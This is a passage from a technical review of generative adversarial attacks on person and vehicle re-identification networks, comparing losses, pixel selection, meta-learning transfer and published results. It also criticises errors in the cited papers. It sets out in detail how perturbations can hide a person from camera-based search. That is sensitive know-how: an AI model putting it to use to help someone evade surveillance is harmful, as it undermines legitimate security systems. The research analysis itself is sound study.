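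The person scores are probably the genuine ones. The same four numbers appear in the experiments on losses, weights and patch sizes, which all concern people, and the neighbouring settings give similar values. Nothing else in the paper supports the vehicle scores. The statement in the text that rank-10 accuracy for vehicles is below 0.4 only repeats the table.

Zhao and colleagues show example searches in which the patch made the system return the wrong vehicles, so the attack evidently works on some queries, though how often is unknown. They conclude that the vehicle search has "almost no defense ability", but the numbers behind this conclusion can't be trusted, and no correction to the article appears to have followed. For now, the published AP-GAN result for VeRi-776 is not a usable measurement of how well the attack works.

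### Other digital attacks on vehicle re-identification

Very little published work could take its place. In *Adversarial Attacks on Vehicle Re-Identification*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2021) compared several attacks on feature distance against one vehicle network, using VeRi-776. They also proposed the Average Furthest-Negative Attack, which they report gives better results in less time. Judging by the name, it is a variant of the Furthest-Negative Attack that Bouniot and colleagues had tested on person re-identification. It uses distances to reference images to alter an image, and is not presented as a generator or patch method. Yu and colleagues noted that few researchers had studied the security of vehicle re-identification.

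This still seems to be the case in 2026. Most later attacks on images of vehicles instead target the detector that finds the vehicle in the video frame. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) optimises a paint pattern for the whole body of a car, using rendered scenes with varied weather and camera angles. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits the vehicle's appearance to resemble its surroundings. If such camouflage works, the system never crops the vehicle, so it has no image to search with. A camouflaged car that the detector does find may still be easy to match to other images of the same car, since a striking paint job is a distinguishing feature.

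*Unveiling Hidden Visual Information* (2024) uses a vehicle re-identification dataset, but its attack reconstructs gallery images that someone has deliberately made unreadable. The attack threatens the privacy of the stored images and doesn't help a vehicle escape a search.

Research on generated patches did continue for person re-identification. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (2024), for example, extends them to systems that match images from different kinds of camera.

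Newer vehicle re-identification networks are more accurate than AP-GAN's target. *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (2026) tested three recent models, including CLIP-ReID, and all three exceeded an mAP of 0.80 on clean VeRi-776 queries, compared with 0.747 for open-VehicleReID. No one seems to have published results for an adversarial patch against any of the three.

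## Generators that reverse the ranking, choose pixels or aim at a target

UAA-GAN and AP-GAN share an attack loss that moves the query's feature vector away from its starting point without specifying a direction. Deep Mis-Ranking (Wang et al., 2020) uses identity labels to move the vector away from other images of the same person and towards images of other people. It can also learn which pixels to change, whereas AP-GAN's mask is fixed in advance.

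Wang and colleagues train a ResNet50-based generator against a target network whose weights and training data they have. They call this a white-box attack, but like AdvGAN it is semi-white-box. The perturbation budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale unless stated otherwise.

### Strangers closer than matches

For each altered query x̃ in a training batch, the ranking loss is

L_rank = max(D_far − D_near + Δ, 0).

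D_far is the squared distance from x̃ to the farthest image of another person, D_near is the squared distance to the nearest image of the same person, and Δ is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when D_far is smaller than D_near by at least Δ, which means every image of another person in the batch ranks above every image of the same person.

Suppose the nearest match is at a squared distance of 0.2, the farthest stranger is at 1.5 and Δ is 0.3. The loss is 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.6. If the alteration moves the match out to 1.4 and the stranger in to 1.0, the same sum is −0.1, so the loss is zero.

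UAA-GAN's loss only pushes the query away, which can leave the true matches nearest. The ranking loss counters this by pulling the query towards whichever non-matching image is currently farthest from it. Minimising the largest distance to a set of points leads to the centre of the smallest ball that contains them, so the query moves towards the middle of the non-matching images. This is more than evasion requires, since ten non-matching images are enough to fill the first page of results.

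The method needs labelled training data, with at least two images of each person in a batch. The printed formula can't be quite what Wang and colleagues ran, because it takes the minimum over all images of the person, including x̃ itself. The distance from x̃ to itself is zero, which would cancel the push away from the matches. The formula also compares altered images with other altered images, while a figure caption in the paper pairs altered images with clean ones, as a real search does.

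(*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* uses "misranking" for any attack that lowers the ranks of good matches. It contrasts this with changing the order within a chosen set of results, which could hurt sales on a shopping site but wouldn't hide the man at the station.)

The complete objective has three more terms:

L = L_GAN + L_class + ζ L_rank + η (1 − MS-SSIM).

The weights ζ and η appear to be 2 and 5, although the appendix uses different symbols for them. L_class attacks the network's predictions for the training identities. A conventional loss would push the image towards the identity with the lowest score. Wang and colleagues spread part of the weight evenly over all the wrong identities, so the generator is also partly rewarded for reaching any of the others.

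The perceptual term is multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM). It compares the contrast and structure of the original and altered images at several sizes, also compares their brightness, and multiplies the results. Identical images score 1. An altered image that scores 0.90 adds 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 to the objective.

Wang and colleagues claim that this loss allows strong noise "without being noticed by humans", but they support the claim only with example images. Lu, Hu and colleagues later measured the attack's output on Market-1501 in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021). MS-SSIM was between 0.89 and 0.95, but ordinary structural similarity, which uses only the full-size image, was between 0.56 and 0.78. Fine noise partly averages out when an image shrinks, so a multi-scale score probably penalises it less.

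### How the attack chooses pixels

The discriminator here scores images as real or altered and produces a map of where noise should go.

The discriminator consists of three convolutional networks that receive the image at full, half and quarter height and width. Each network produces feature maps at several resolutions, and the discriminator combines maps of equal size from the three. It then doubles the size of the coarsest combined map, adds the next finer one, and repeats. The result reflects both overall layout and fine texture. A few final layers turn it into a response map with one value λ per pixel.

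The attack then has to pick k pixels from this map. A hard choice has no useful gradient, because a small change in λ usually leaves the same pixels selected. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the hard choice with probabilities during part of the calculation:

1. For each pixel, draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute N = −log(−log U). This is a sample of Gumbel noise.
2. Compute exp((log λ + N)/τ) for each pixel and divide by the sum over all pixels. This gives a probability p for each. (Wang and colleagues print the noise inside the logarithm, which would sometimes require the logarithm of a negative number.)
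3. When computing the altered image, keep the k pixels with the highest p and drop the others.
4. When computing gradients, use p itself in place of the hard choice.

If four pixels have λ values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, then without noise and with τ = 1 their probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Lowering τ to 0.5 changes them to 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, which is closer to 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the rest. With k = 2, the attack keeps the first two pixels. The random noise sometimes moves another pixel into the top two, so training also includes other positions.

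The final perturbation is the mask multiplied by the generator's noise. The attacker sets k, which covers the whole image in the main experiments.

### Results with a budget of 16

Wang and colleagues compare their generator with two baselines. GAP (generative adversarial perturbations) is an earlier generator attack, and PGD (projected gradient descent) is a form of the iterative gradient method. The table shows results on Market-1501. AlignedReID matches horizontal stripes of two images even when the stripes are at different heights, and HACNN uses attention to weight parts of the image. CamStyle+Era is a ResNet50 trained with additional images from a GAN.

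| Target network | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, GAP | Rank-1, PGD | Rank-1, Deep Mis-Ranking | Rank-10, Deep Mis-Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 83.1% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Mudeep | 73.0% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| AlignedReID | 91.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| PCB | 88.6% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
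| HACNN | 90.6% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| CamStyle+Era | 86.6% | 6.9% | 15.4% | 3.9% | 10.0% |

The text says that every rank-1 accuracy falls below 3.9%, but PCB is at 5.0% and CamStyle+Era is at exactly 3.9%. With PCB, the operator would still find the man on her first page in one search in seven. The text also names Mudeep and PCB as the most robust systems, but the Market-1501 results don't support this for Mudeep, since the plain ResNet50 kept more than twice as many correct first results as Mudeep.

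The part-based design that helped PCB and MGN against other attacks helps less here. The opposite-direction attack of Zheng and colleagues reduced PCB's rank-1 accuracy to 34.0% at the same budget. AlignedReID, which also uses local features, scored below the plain ResNet50.

Deep Mis-Ranking matches or beats both baselines on every rank-1 score in the table, but the PGD baseline looks weak. On DukeMTMC-reID, PGD left CamStyle+Era with a rank-10 accuracy of 39.9%, which is high for an attack that has the network's weights and a budget of 16 levels. On Market-1501, PGD left ResNet50 with an mAP of 0.046, while Bai and colleagues' gradient attack on feature distance left another ResNet50 with 0.004 on a budget of only 5. Wang and colleagues don't say which loss PGD maximised. If it was the class loss, the comparison mostly repeats the finding that attacks on class predictions work poorly against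 a search.

They also report results for CUHK03, a dataset of 28,192 images of 1,467 people, where the attack cut rank-1 accuracy to 0.4% or less for five of six networks. For the sixth, AlignedReID, the reported rank-1, rank-5 and rank-10 accuracies after the attack are 1.4%, 3.7% and 5.4%. These are exactly the same as on Market-1501, although the network's clean rank-1 accuracy is 30 points lower on CUHK03. This looks like a copying error similar to the one in AP-GAN's vehicle results, so the scores need checking.

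### What the ranking loss adds

The remaining experiments all attack AlignedReID on Market-1501. In the first of these, Wang and colleagues vary the attack loss.

| Attack loss | Rank-1 | Rank-10 | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 91.8% | 98.1% | 0.791 |
| Conventional class loss | 28.5% | 51.4% | 0.238 |
| Relaxed class loss | 13.7% | 28.7% | 0.125 |
| Ranking loss | 4.5% | 12.5% | 0.051 |
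| Relaxed class loss and ranking loss | 1.4% | 5.4% | 0.023 |

The ranking loss is much more effective than either class loss, as expected, since it acts on the distances the search uses. Adding the relaxed class loss still more than halves rank-10 accuracy. The class scores come from the same feature vector as the distances, so moving a query far into another identity's region can also change its neighbours.

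The table doesn't show whether the attack needs labels. Wang and colleagues did not test pushing matching images apart without also pulling mismatched ones together, or using a label-free loss like UAA-GAN's in the same generator. In the gradient attacks of Bouniot and colleagues, labels made the attack stronger, but the attack already made the re-identification search fail without them.

The budget matters more. Rank-10 accuracy was 0.8% at 20 levels and 46.6% at 10 levels, where rank-1 accuracy was 24.4%. Wang and colleagues describe the result at 10 levels as good, but an operator who looks at the top ten results would still find the right person in nearly half of searches.

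### Fewer pixels, stronger noise

The next experiment limits how many pixels the attack may change. In the relaxed versions, Wang and colleagues allow stronger noise to compensate for changing fewer pixels, but they do not say how strong.

| Share of pixels changed | Noise limit | Rank-1 | Rank-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 16 | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| 1/2 | 16 | 39.3% | 62.4% |
| 1/4 | 16 | 72.7% | 89.7% |
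| 1/4 | relaxed | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 1/8 | relaxed | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/16 | relaxed | 8.2% | 17.8% |
| 1/32 | relaxed | 59.4% | 82.2% |
| 1/64 | relaxed | 75.5% | 91.6% |

The paper's conclusion that half the pixels are enough for a full attack doesn't fit a rank-1 accuracy of 39.3%. The paper also gives 1/32 as the smallest workable share with relaxed noise, but at that share more than four in five searches still return a true match on the first page. The results support 1/16 as the limit.

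The linear model may explain why the attack breaks down about there. No pixel value can change by more than 255 levels. If 1/16 of the pixels changed by that much, the average change over the whole image would be about 16 levels, the budget at which the full-size attack works. If 1/32 of them did, the average would be about 8, and the full-size attack was already much weaker at 10. Real pixels usually can't change by the full 255, since a mid-grey value can move by only about 128 in either direction.

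Stronger noise on fewer pixels is also easier to see. According to their appendix, Wang and colleagues lowered the weight of the perceptual loss from 5 towards 0 as they reduced the number of pixels, so training penalised visible noise least in the sparsest versions.

The comparison of random and learned pixel positions gives thin support for the claim that the method finds the sensitive locations. With a budget of 40 and a limited number of pixels, Gaussian noise left rank-1 accuracy at 81.9% in random positions and 79.4% in the learned ones. For uniform noise, the scores were 51.1% and 50.7%. Learned noise in the learned positions brought accuracy down to 39.7%. Moving random noise to the learned positions therefore lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 points, while replacing uniform noise with learned noise in those positions lowered it by 11.

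When an eighth of the pixels are selected, their positions across all Market-1501 queries concentrate in the upper half of the image, where the upper body is. Wang and colleagues infer that this region dominates the matching, which is plausible because clothing on the torso is large, visible from most angles and often distinctive. For a single query, however, the selected pixels are scattered, so they could not be printed on a jacket as one patch.

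### Does the generator need a discriminator?

Removing the discriminator from UAA-GAN left its strength unchanged on a landmark network. But Wang and colleagues' attack was much weaker when they replaced their multi-stage discriminator with PatchGAN, a common design that scores small areas of the image separately. At a budget of 10, rank-1 accuracy after the attack was 53.3% with PatchGAN and 24.4% with the multi-stage discriminator.

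They attribute this to the finer detail that the multi-stage design captures. But a discriminator that constrains the generator less would also produce a stronger attack, with more visible noise. They report no measure of image quality for the two versions, so either explanation is possible. If their code follows the printed GAN loss, the discriminator receives two different clean images as a real pair and an image with its altered copy as a false pair. It could then tell the pairs apart just because the false one shows the same picture twice, without detecting any noise.

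Lu and colleagues dropped the discriminator. They argue that it makes images hard to distinguish only for another network, not for people, and that training the two networks against each other is unstable. Their Symmetric Saliency-based Auto-Encoder (SSAE) has one encoder and two decoders. One decoder outputs noise, with each value limited to 0.1. The other outputs a saliency map, which the method rescales to between 0 and 1 and multiplies by the noise. The map can reduce the noise gradually towards the background, which avoids the visible edge that a mask of ones and zeros would leave.

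The main loss is 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between the original and altered feature vectors, and it needs no labels. It is half the opposite-direction objective of Zheng and colleagues. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* had also presented an objective based on cosine similarity, with a penalty on pixel changes, as one nobody had tried in exactly that form. Two smaller terms keep the length of the feature vector constant and limit the saliency map. Lu and colleagues add them only after 20 of the 40 epochs, because the saliency term would otherwise dominate training.

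They attacked the networks Wang and colleagues had supplied, with the same weights, so the Market-1501 scores are directly comparable except for the difference in budget.

| Target network | Rank-1, Deep Mis-Ranking | Rank-1, SSAE | Structural similarity, Deep Mis-Ranking | Structural similarity, SSAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 3.7% | 2.1% | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Mudeep | 1.7% | 8.4% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
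| AlignedReID | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| PCB | 5.0% | 9.2% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| HACNN | 0.9% | 5.5% | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CamStyle+Era | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| HHL | 3.6% | 1.5% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| SPGAN | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 0.94 |

SSAE is stronger than Deep Mis-Ranking on four of the eight networks and weaker on the other four. On CUHK03 it is weaker on all five networks. The mAP scores for CUHK03 can't be compared because the Deep Mis-Ranking column contains rank-5 accuracies instead. Lu and colleagues present image quality as SSAE's main advantage and suggest that GAN training made Deep Mis-Ranking's images worse.

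A smaller budget is the simpler explanation. SSAE's limit of 0.1 applies to normalised images. Normalisation usually divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the limit is roughly 0.023 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 6 levels out of 255, compared with 16 for Deep Mis-Ranking. The reported peak signal-to-noise ratios also fit this explanation. They differ by 8.5 to 10.7 decibels, so Deep Mis-Ranking's typical pixel change was about 2.7 to 3.4 times as large as SSAE's.

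This weakens the argument about image quality but makes the attack more impressive. Against AlignedReID, SSAE cut rank-1 accuracy to 0.9% with a perturbation of about 6 levels, while Deep Mis-Ranking cut it to 24.4% with 10. A generator can therefore attack a re-identification network very effectively without a discriminator or labels. Lu and colleagues did not train a version of SSAE with a discriminator, so it is still unknown whether one would improve its images at the same perturbation budget.

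Their tests on image classifiers show how GAN training can fail. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, AdvGAN had no effect on three of five networks, and its output was almost identical to the input. The generator had apparently learned to pass the discriminator by changing almost nothing. AdvGAN worked well on the other two networks and beat SSAE on one of them. Different loss weights might have fixed the three failures.

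SSAE uses a generator, which makes it faster than gradient-based attacks. Attacking a ResNet18 classifier on one graphics card, it processed 27 images per second, compared with 61 for AdvGAN, 12 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.4 for PGD.

### Aiming at a chosen image

All these generators are meant for evasion. The Adaptive Targeted Attack GAN (ATA-GAN) is instead meant to make a search return what it would return for a target image the attacker chooses. *GAN-Based Adversarial Attacks on Image Retrieval*, an undated laboratory page from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes the method. The underlying paper is very probably *Generating Adaptive Targeted Adversarial Examples for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Pan, Zhu and Liu, 2022), which has a closely matching title and comes from the same university.

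The generator takes two images, the original and the target. Its Feature Integration Module combines them using attention, a learned weighting of features, emphasising those of the target and suppressing those of the original. From this combination, the generator produces a perturbation for the original image. Retrieval datasets have no class labels to aim at, so the target's feature vector guides the training.

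Unlike *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, which optimises every altered image separately, ATA-GAN trains once and then accepts any pair of original and target.

The university trained it on SfM120k, a collection of landmark photographs, and tested it on Oxford5K and Paris6K. It reports that the results for the altered image and for the target were more than 91.2% similar, but doesn't define the measure. If the figure is the share of results the two lists have in common, about nine of the first ten images would match. One example starts from random noise, so the generator can apparently create the target's features without an original photograph. The university doesn't state a perturbation budget, so it isn't possible to say how closely the altered photographs resemble the originals.

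In person search, an attack like this would hide someone and might also lead an operator to follow the wrong person. If the altered query's feature vector matched another person's, the first page of results would fill with images of that person. The published ATA-GAN results cover only landmarks, where the target building looks very different from most others. In a gallery of pedestrians, the altered query would have to be closer to the chosen person than to everyone else in similar clothes.

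## Attacks on unseen models and datasets

An attacker without access to the target network has to train the generator on a surrogate model and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Researchers measure transfer with three tests.

- **Unseen model:** the target network has a different architecture from the surrogate, but both learned from the same dataset, and the queries come from it too.
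- **Unseen dataset:** the target has the surrogate's architecture but learned from another dataset, which also supplies the queries. Its weights therefore differ as well.
- **Both unseen:** the architecture, the training data and the queries are all new to the generator.

The both-unseen test is the closest to the outsider's situation.

### Early results

Zhao and colleagues measured the transfer of UAA-GAN and AP-GAN only on the Paris6K landmarks, not on people or vehicles. Transfer was stronger within a network family, such as VGG16 with different kinds of pooling, than between VGG16 and ResNet101. A UAA-GAN generator trained on ResNet101 with max pooling lowered the mAP of VGG16 with max pooling by about a third, from 0.788 to 0.515.

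Wang and colleagues tested transfer on person re-identification. They trained the Deep Mis-Ranking generator against AlignedReID with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, then used it on other targets. They don't give clean scores for AlignedReID on DukeMTMC-reID or MSMT17. The two in the table come from *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification* (Subramanyam, 2023), which used a separately trained copy of the model, so the drops on those datasets are approximate.

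| Test | Generator's dataset | Target network and dataset | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, attacked | Rank-10, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen dataset | Market-1501 | AlignedReID, CUHK03 | 61.5% | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Unseen dataset | Market-1501 | AlignedReID, DukeMTMC-reID | 80.5% | 17.7% | 32.6% |
| Unseen dataset | Market-1501 | AlignedReID, MSMT17 | 67.6% | 35.1% | 55.8% |
| Unseen dataset | CUHK03 | AlignedReID, Market-1501 | 91.8% | 34.3% | 58.6% |
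| Unseen model | Market-1501 | PCB, Market-1501 | 88.6% | 31.7% | 53.2% |
| Unseen model | Market-1501 | HACNN, Market-1501 | 90.6% | 14.8% | 29.8% |
| Unseen model | Market-1501 | LSRO, Market-1501 | 89.9% | 17.0% | 35.1% |
| Both unseen | Market-1501 | HACNN, CUHK03 | 48.0% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Both unseen | Market-1501 | LSRO, DukeMTMC-reID | 72.0% | 19.4% | 34.7% |

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the attack works almost as well on an unseen dataset as with full access is roughly true for CUHK03 but not for the other datasets. On Market-1501, the generator trained on CUHK03 left a true match on the first page in 59% of searches, compared with 5% for the generator trained on Market-1501. On MSMT17, an operator would still find the right person on the first page more than half the time. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take this result as proof that the attack works in real scenes, because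 the dataset covers many places and times of day.

The target dataset seems to matter more than the number of unknowns. Against HACNN, the attack removed 84% of rank-1 accuracy when only the model was unseen, and 93% when the dataset was unseen too. The unseen dataset was CUHK03, where half of queries fail even without an attack. When true matches are barely closer to the query than images of other people, a small shift in the query's feature vector can change the ranking, so even a weakened perturbation may be enough. A low score on CUHK03 is therefore weak evidence that the attack transfers well.

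Another test, in which both the model and the dataset were unseen, limited the attack to 4,000 pixels. Mudeep's rank-1 accuracy on CUHK03 fell from 32.1% to 19.4%, and its rank-10 accuracy fell from 64.1% to 34.9%.

Wang and colleagues also write that they "have fooled a real-world system". They found no public re-identification service to attack, so they used a Baidu service that detects people and lists their attributes. They altered pictures from Google of people with backpacks and uploaded them, and the service classified the people as having no backpack. They show six examples, with perturbation budgets of 20 to 40, above the 16 used in the main experiments. They report no success rate and no control with random noise. The service doesn't search a gallery, so the result doesn't show whether the attack disrupts ranking.

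### Training on simulated targets

An ordinary generator learns whatever misleads its surrogate, including quirks that no other network shares. Meta-learning tries to prevent this by simulating a change of target during training. It uses two steps:

1. In the meta-training step, a copy of the generator with weights θ takes one ordinary training step, which gives θ′ = θ − ηg. Here g is the gradient of the loss on the first task, and η is the step size.
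2. In the meta-test step, the updated copy attacks a different dataset or network, and the loss L_test(θ′) on this second task determines how the original weights θ change.

For a small η, the loss in the meta-test step is approximately

L_test(θ′) ≈ L_test(θ) − η g·h,

where h is the gradient of the second task's loss. The product g·h is positive when both tasks call for similar changes to the weights, and negative when they call for opposite ones. Minimising the left side therefore favours weights for which progress on one task is also progress on the other. Training on both tasks at once would minimise the two losses without this extra term.

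Subramanyam's Meta Generative Attack (MeGA) applies the idea to datasets. In the main experiments, it uses Market-1501 for the meta-training step and MSMT17 for the meta-test step, with the ranking loss from Deep Mis-Ranking. Both steps use the same surrogate network, so the procedure simulates an unseen dataset but not an unseen model.

Subramanyam uses a soft mask that is meant to make the attack work better on unseen models. The method computes the gradient of a triplet loss with respect to each pixel, sets M = sigmoid(|gradient|), and multiplies the generator's input by 1 − M. This dims the pixels that the surrogate relies on most, so the generator has to use other pixels. Unlike AP-GAN's mask, the soft mask does not restrict which pixels the attack may change.

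The formula halves the brightness of even a pixel with no gradient, because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. A gradient of 2 would leave 12% of the brightness, but a gradient of 0.01 would leave 49.8%. Unless the code rescales the gradients, the mask may do little more than darken the whole image evenly.

The table gives rank-1 accuracy for generators trained against AlignedReID with a budget of 16. All of them use the labels of Market-1501.

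| Target network and dataset | Clean | Neither addition | Mask | Meta-learning | Both (MeGA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignedReID, Market-1501 | 91.2% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| PCB, Market-1501 | 92.9% | 29.7% | 28.9% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| HACNN, Market-1501 | 90.9% | 20.2% | 19.5% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| AlignedReID, DukeMTMC-reID | 80.5% | 21.1% | 21.7% | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| PCB, DukeMTMC-reID | 84.5% | 15.7% | 16.0% | 12.9% | 14.0% |
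| HACNN, DukeMTMC-reID | 80.1% | 21.9% | 22.2% | 6.6% | 5.4% |

Averaged over the six targets, rank-1 accuracy is 19.1% with neither the mask nor meta-learning, 19.0% with the mask alone, 7.8% with meta-learning alone and 8.5% with both. Here, nearly all of the attack's improvement comes from meta-learning and the extra dataset it uses.

MeGA also did better than Deep Mis-Ranking on MSMT17, the hardest dataset. With DukeMTMC-reID in the meta-test step, it lowered AlignedReID's rank-10 accuracy to 33.4%, compared with 55.8% for Deep Mis-Ranking at the same budget. At 33.4%, the right person appears in the top ten results in about one search in three.

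How well the attack transfers still depends on the surrogate. With a plain ResNet50 as the surrogate and DukeMTMC-reID as the unseen dataset, meta-learning reduced the rank-1 accuracy of another ResNet50 from 24.9% to 7.5%. It did not reduce HACNN's accuracy, which was 58.5% before and 59.0% after. Subramanyam suggests that this is because ResNet50 is too basic or because HACNN is built from different components. The difference in components can't be the whole explanation, because AlignedReID is also commonly built on ResNet50, and attacks trained on it transferred well to HACNN.

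Labels also made the attack stronger. Subramanyam tested it without meta-learning, using unlabelled images and a surrogate trained without labels. Generators trained this way on MSMT17 lowered the rank-1 accuracy of OSNet, a compact re-identification network, on Market-1501 from 94.2% to 52.3% without the mask and 47.5% with it. The mask was more useful in this setting. When an unlabelled version with the mask was trained on the smaller Market-1501 and tested on MSMT17, it lowered OSNet's rank-1 accuracy only from 74.9% to 66.3%, so an outsider with a modest collection of unlabelled images would gain little from it.

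### MTGA: simulating new networks as well

The Meta Transferable Generative Attack (MTGA), from *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, changes the network between the two steps too. Bian, Liu and colleagues at Hunan University collected three surrogate networks (a plain ResNet50, PCB and a vision transformer), all trained on DukeMTMC-reID, and three datasets (DukeMTMC-reID, CUHK03 and MSMT17). Each training round works like this:

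1. The program picks two different networks and batches from two different datasets.
2. A copy of the generator takes one step against the first network, using the first batch. The loss rewards distance from the original feature vector and needs no identity labels. A discriminator adds the usual GAN loss.
3. The updated copy makes perturbations for the second batch, and the program erases parts of them. It divides the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and, in 80% of cases, removes the perturbation from a fifth of them. For a crop of 256 by 128 pixels, that is about 26 of 128 squares.
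4. The second network extracts the feature vectors, with altered normalisation.
5. The program repeats steps 1 to 4 for five pairs of networks and datasets, averages the losses from step 4, and updates the original generator.

The erasing stops the generator from relying on one part of the body, since the perturbation there may be missing. The altered normalisation imitates a network trained on other images. Many convolutional networks contain layers that rescale features using a mean and a spread stored from the training data. MTGA mixes the stored values with values from another dataset:

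μ_mix = λμ₂ + (1 − λ)μ₁.

If the stored mean μ₂ is 2.0, the other dataset's mean μ₁ is 3.0 and λ is 0.4, the layer uses 2.6. The program draws a new λ each time, so one network can stand in for many networks.

To summarise the results, Bian and colleagues use the mean Drop Rate (mDR). If A is the average mAP of several target networks on clean queries and A′ is their average on altered ones, then

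mDR = (A − A′)/A.

In the test with unseen models and an unseen dataset, eight networks trained on Market-1501 averaged an mAP of 0.767. MTGA lowered this to 0.233 with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, so the mDR is (0.767 − 0.233)/0.767, or 69.6%.

Without meta-learning, and with only one surrogate and one dataset, the mDR was 40.2%. Meta-learning with the full collection raised it to 64.5%, adding the erasing raised it to 66.7%, and adding the altered normalisation raised it to 69.6%. The largest gain has two causes, because meta-learning was added together with more networks and data. Bian and colleagues therefore also trained the attacks on the whole collection without meta-learning, a control missing from the MeGA experiments. This raised the mDR of Deep Mis-Ranking from 43.8% to 59.1%, and MTGA trained in the same way reached 64.0%. So meta-learning itself adds perhaps 6 points, while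 a wider choice of surrogates and images adds considerably more.

Removing the discriminator made the attack slightly weaker, with the average mAP after the attack rising from 0.233 to 0.252. The researchers argue that a discriminator helps transfer because it works like a defence that the generator has to overcome. But the strongest attack on these eight targets doesn't use a discriminator.

Bian and colleagues also tested a case that the three standard tests omit, in which the target model searches images unlike those it was trained on. This could happen if a station ran a public model without further training it on images from its own cameras. Eight networks trained on Market-1501 had an average mAP of 0.380 on clean queries from another dataset, VIPeR. MTGA lowered it to 0.185, an mDR of 51.3%. The relative drop is smaller than in the both-unseen test, but mAP was already low before the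 attack.

### AP-Attack: changing what the clothes appear to be

*Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, by mostly the same authors as MTGA, introduces AP-Attack (Attribute-aware Prompt Attack). The attack is based on the idea that different networks rely on different details, but all of them have to distinguish people by much the same attributes, such as clothes, hair, shoes and bags. A perturbation that damages all of these should therefore transfer well.

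AP-Attack uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to extract the attributes. CLIP's separate image and text networks place an image and a matching caption close together in a shared feature space. AP-Attack uses CLIP-ReID, a version adapted to re-identification on DukeMTMC-reID.

Training starts with five small inversion networks. Each takes CLIP's feature vector for an image and outputs a pseudo-token, a list of numbers that the text network accepts in place of a word. The five pseudo-tokens fill the blanks in a fixed sentence about the person's upper clothing, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and carried items. Training moves the finished sentence's features toward those of images of the same person and away from those of other people, so it requires identity labels.

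Next, the inversion networks stay fixed while the generator trains. For each attribute i, let S be the pseudo-token of the original image, S′ that of the altered image, and Sⁿ the least similar pseudo-token in the batch. The loss is

Lᵢ = max(0, ‖S′ − Sⁿ‖ − ‖S′ − S‖ + α).

Each attribute loss combines a push with a pull, like the ranking loss of Deep Mis-Ranking. In effect, it aims to make CLIP's representation of the man's dark jacket resemble whichever one in the batch is least like it. The full objective is the sum of the five attribute losses and one more loss of the same form, computed on the surrogate's feature vectors. It has no GAN loss, so AP-Attack isn't a GAN even though it uses a generator.

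Training doesn't force the pseudo-token for shoes to describe only shoes, since all five inversion networks receive the same vector for the whole image and the loss depends only on the complete sentence. To check, the researchers compared pseudo-tokens with a list of descriptive words and found that the closest words fitted the example images. They don't report how often this held across a whole dataset.

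An experiment that adds the parts one at a time, in the both-unseen test, shows where the strength comes from:

| Generator's attack loss | Average mAP after the attack | mDR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate's features only | 0.458 | 40.3% |
| Plus CLIP's image features | 0.279 | 63.6% |
| Plus one text description of the whole person | 0.259 | 66.2% |
| Plus five attribute pseudo-tokens | 0.212 | 72.4% |

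Each of the last three rows adds one kind of CLIP feature to the surrogate's features. Most of the improvement comes from attacking CLIP's image features, which amounts to using a second, very different surrogate. The attributes add another 9 points.

### The claimed gain of 22.9%

The AP-Attack paper reports that its method beats earlier ones by 22.9% in the both-unseen test. The table below combines its results with those from the MTGA paper, which used the same eight target architectures and the same budget of 8 levels. The clean average mAP was 0.650 on DukeMTMC-reID (the unseen-model test) and 0.767 on Market-1501 (the both-unseen test). PDCL-Attack is an earlier generator attack that also uses CLIP, with learned text prompts for each class.

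| Attack | mDR, unseen model | mDR, both unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetaAttack | 24.6% | 22.3% |
| Deep Mis-Ranking | 73.1% | 43.8% |
| PDCL-Attack | 70.8% | 49.5% |
| Deep Mis-Ranking, three surrogates and three datasets | 85.2% | 59.1% |
| MTGA | 88.2% | 69.6% |
| AP-Attack | 89.4% | 72.4% |

The AP-Attack paper reports a gain of 22.9 percentage points (72.4 versus 49.5), but its comparison leaves out MTGA, which the same group had developed. Compared with MTGA, the gain is only 2.8 points when both the model and dataset are unseen, and 1.2 points in the unseen-model test. AP-Attack uses one re-identification dataset instead of MTGA's three, although it also benefits from CLIP's enormous training set.

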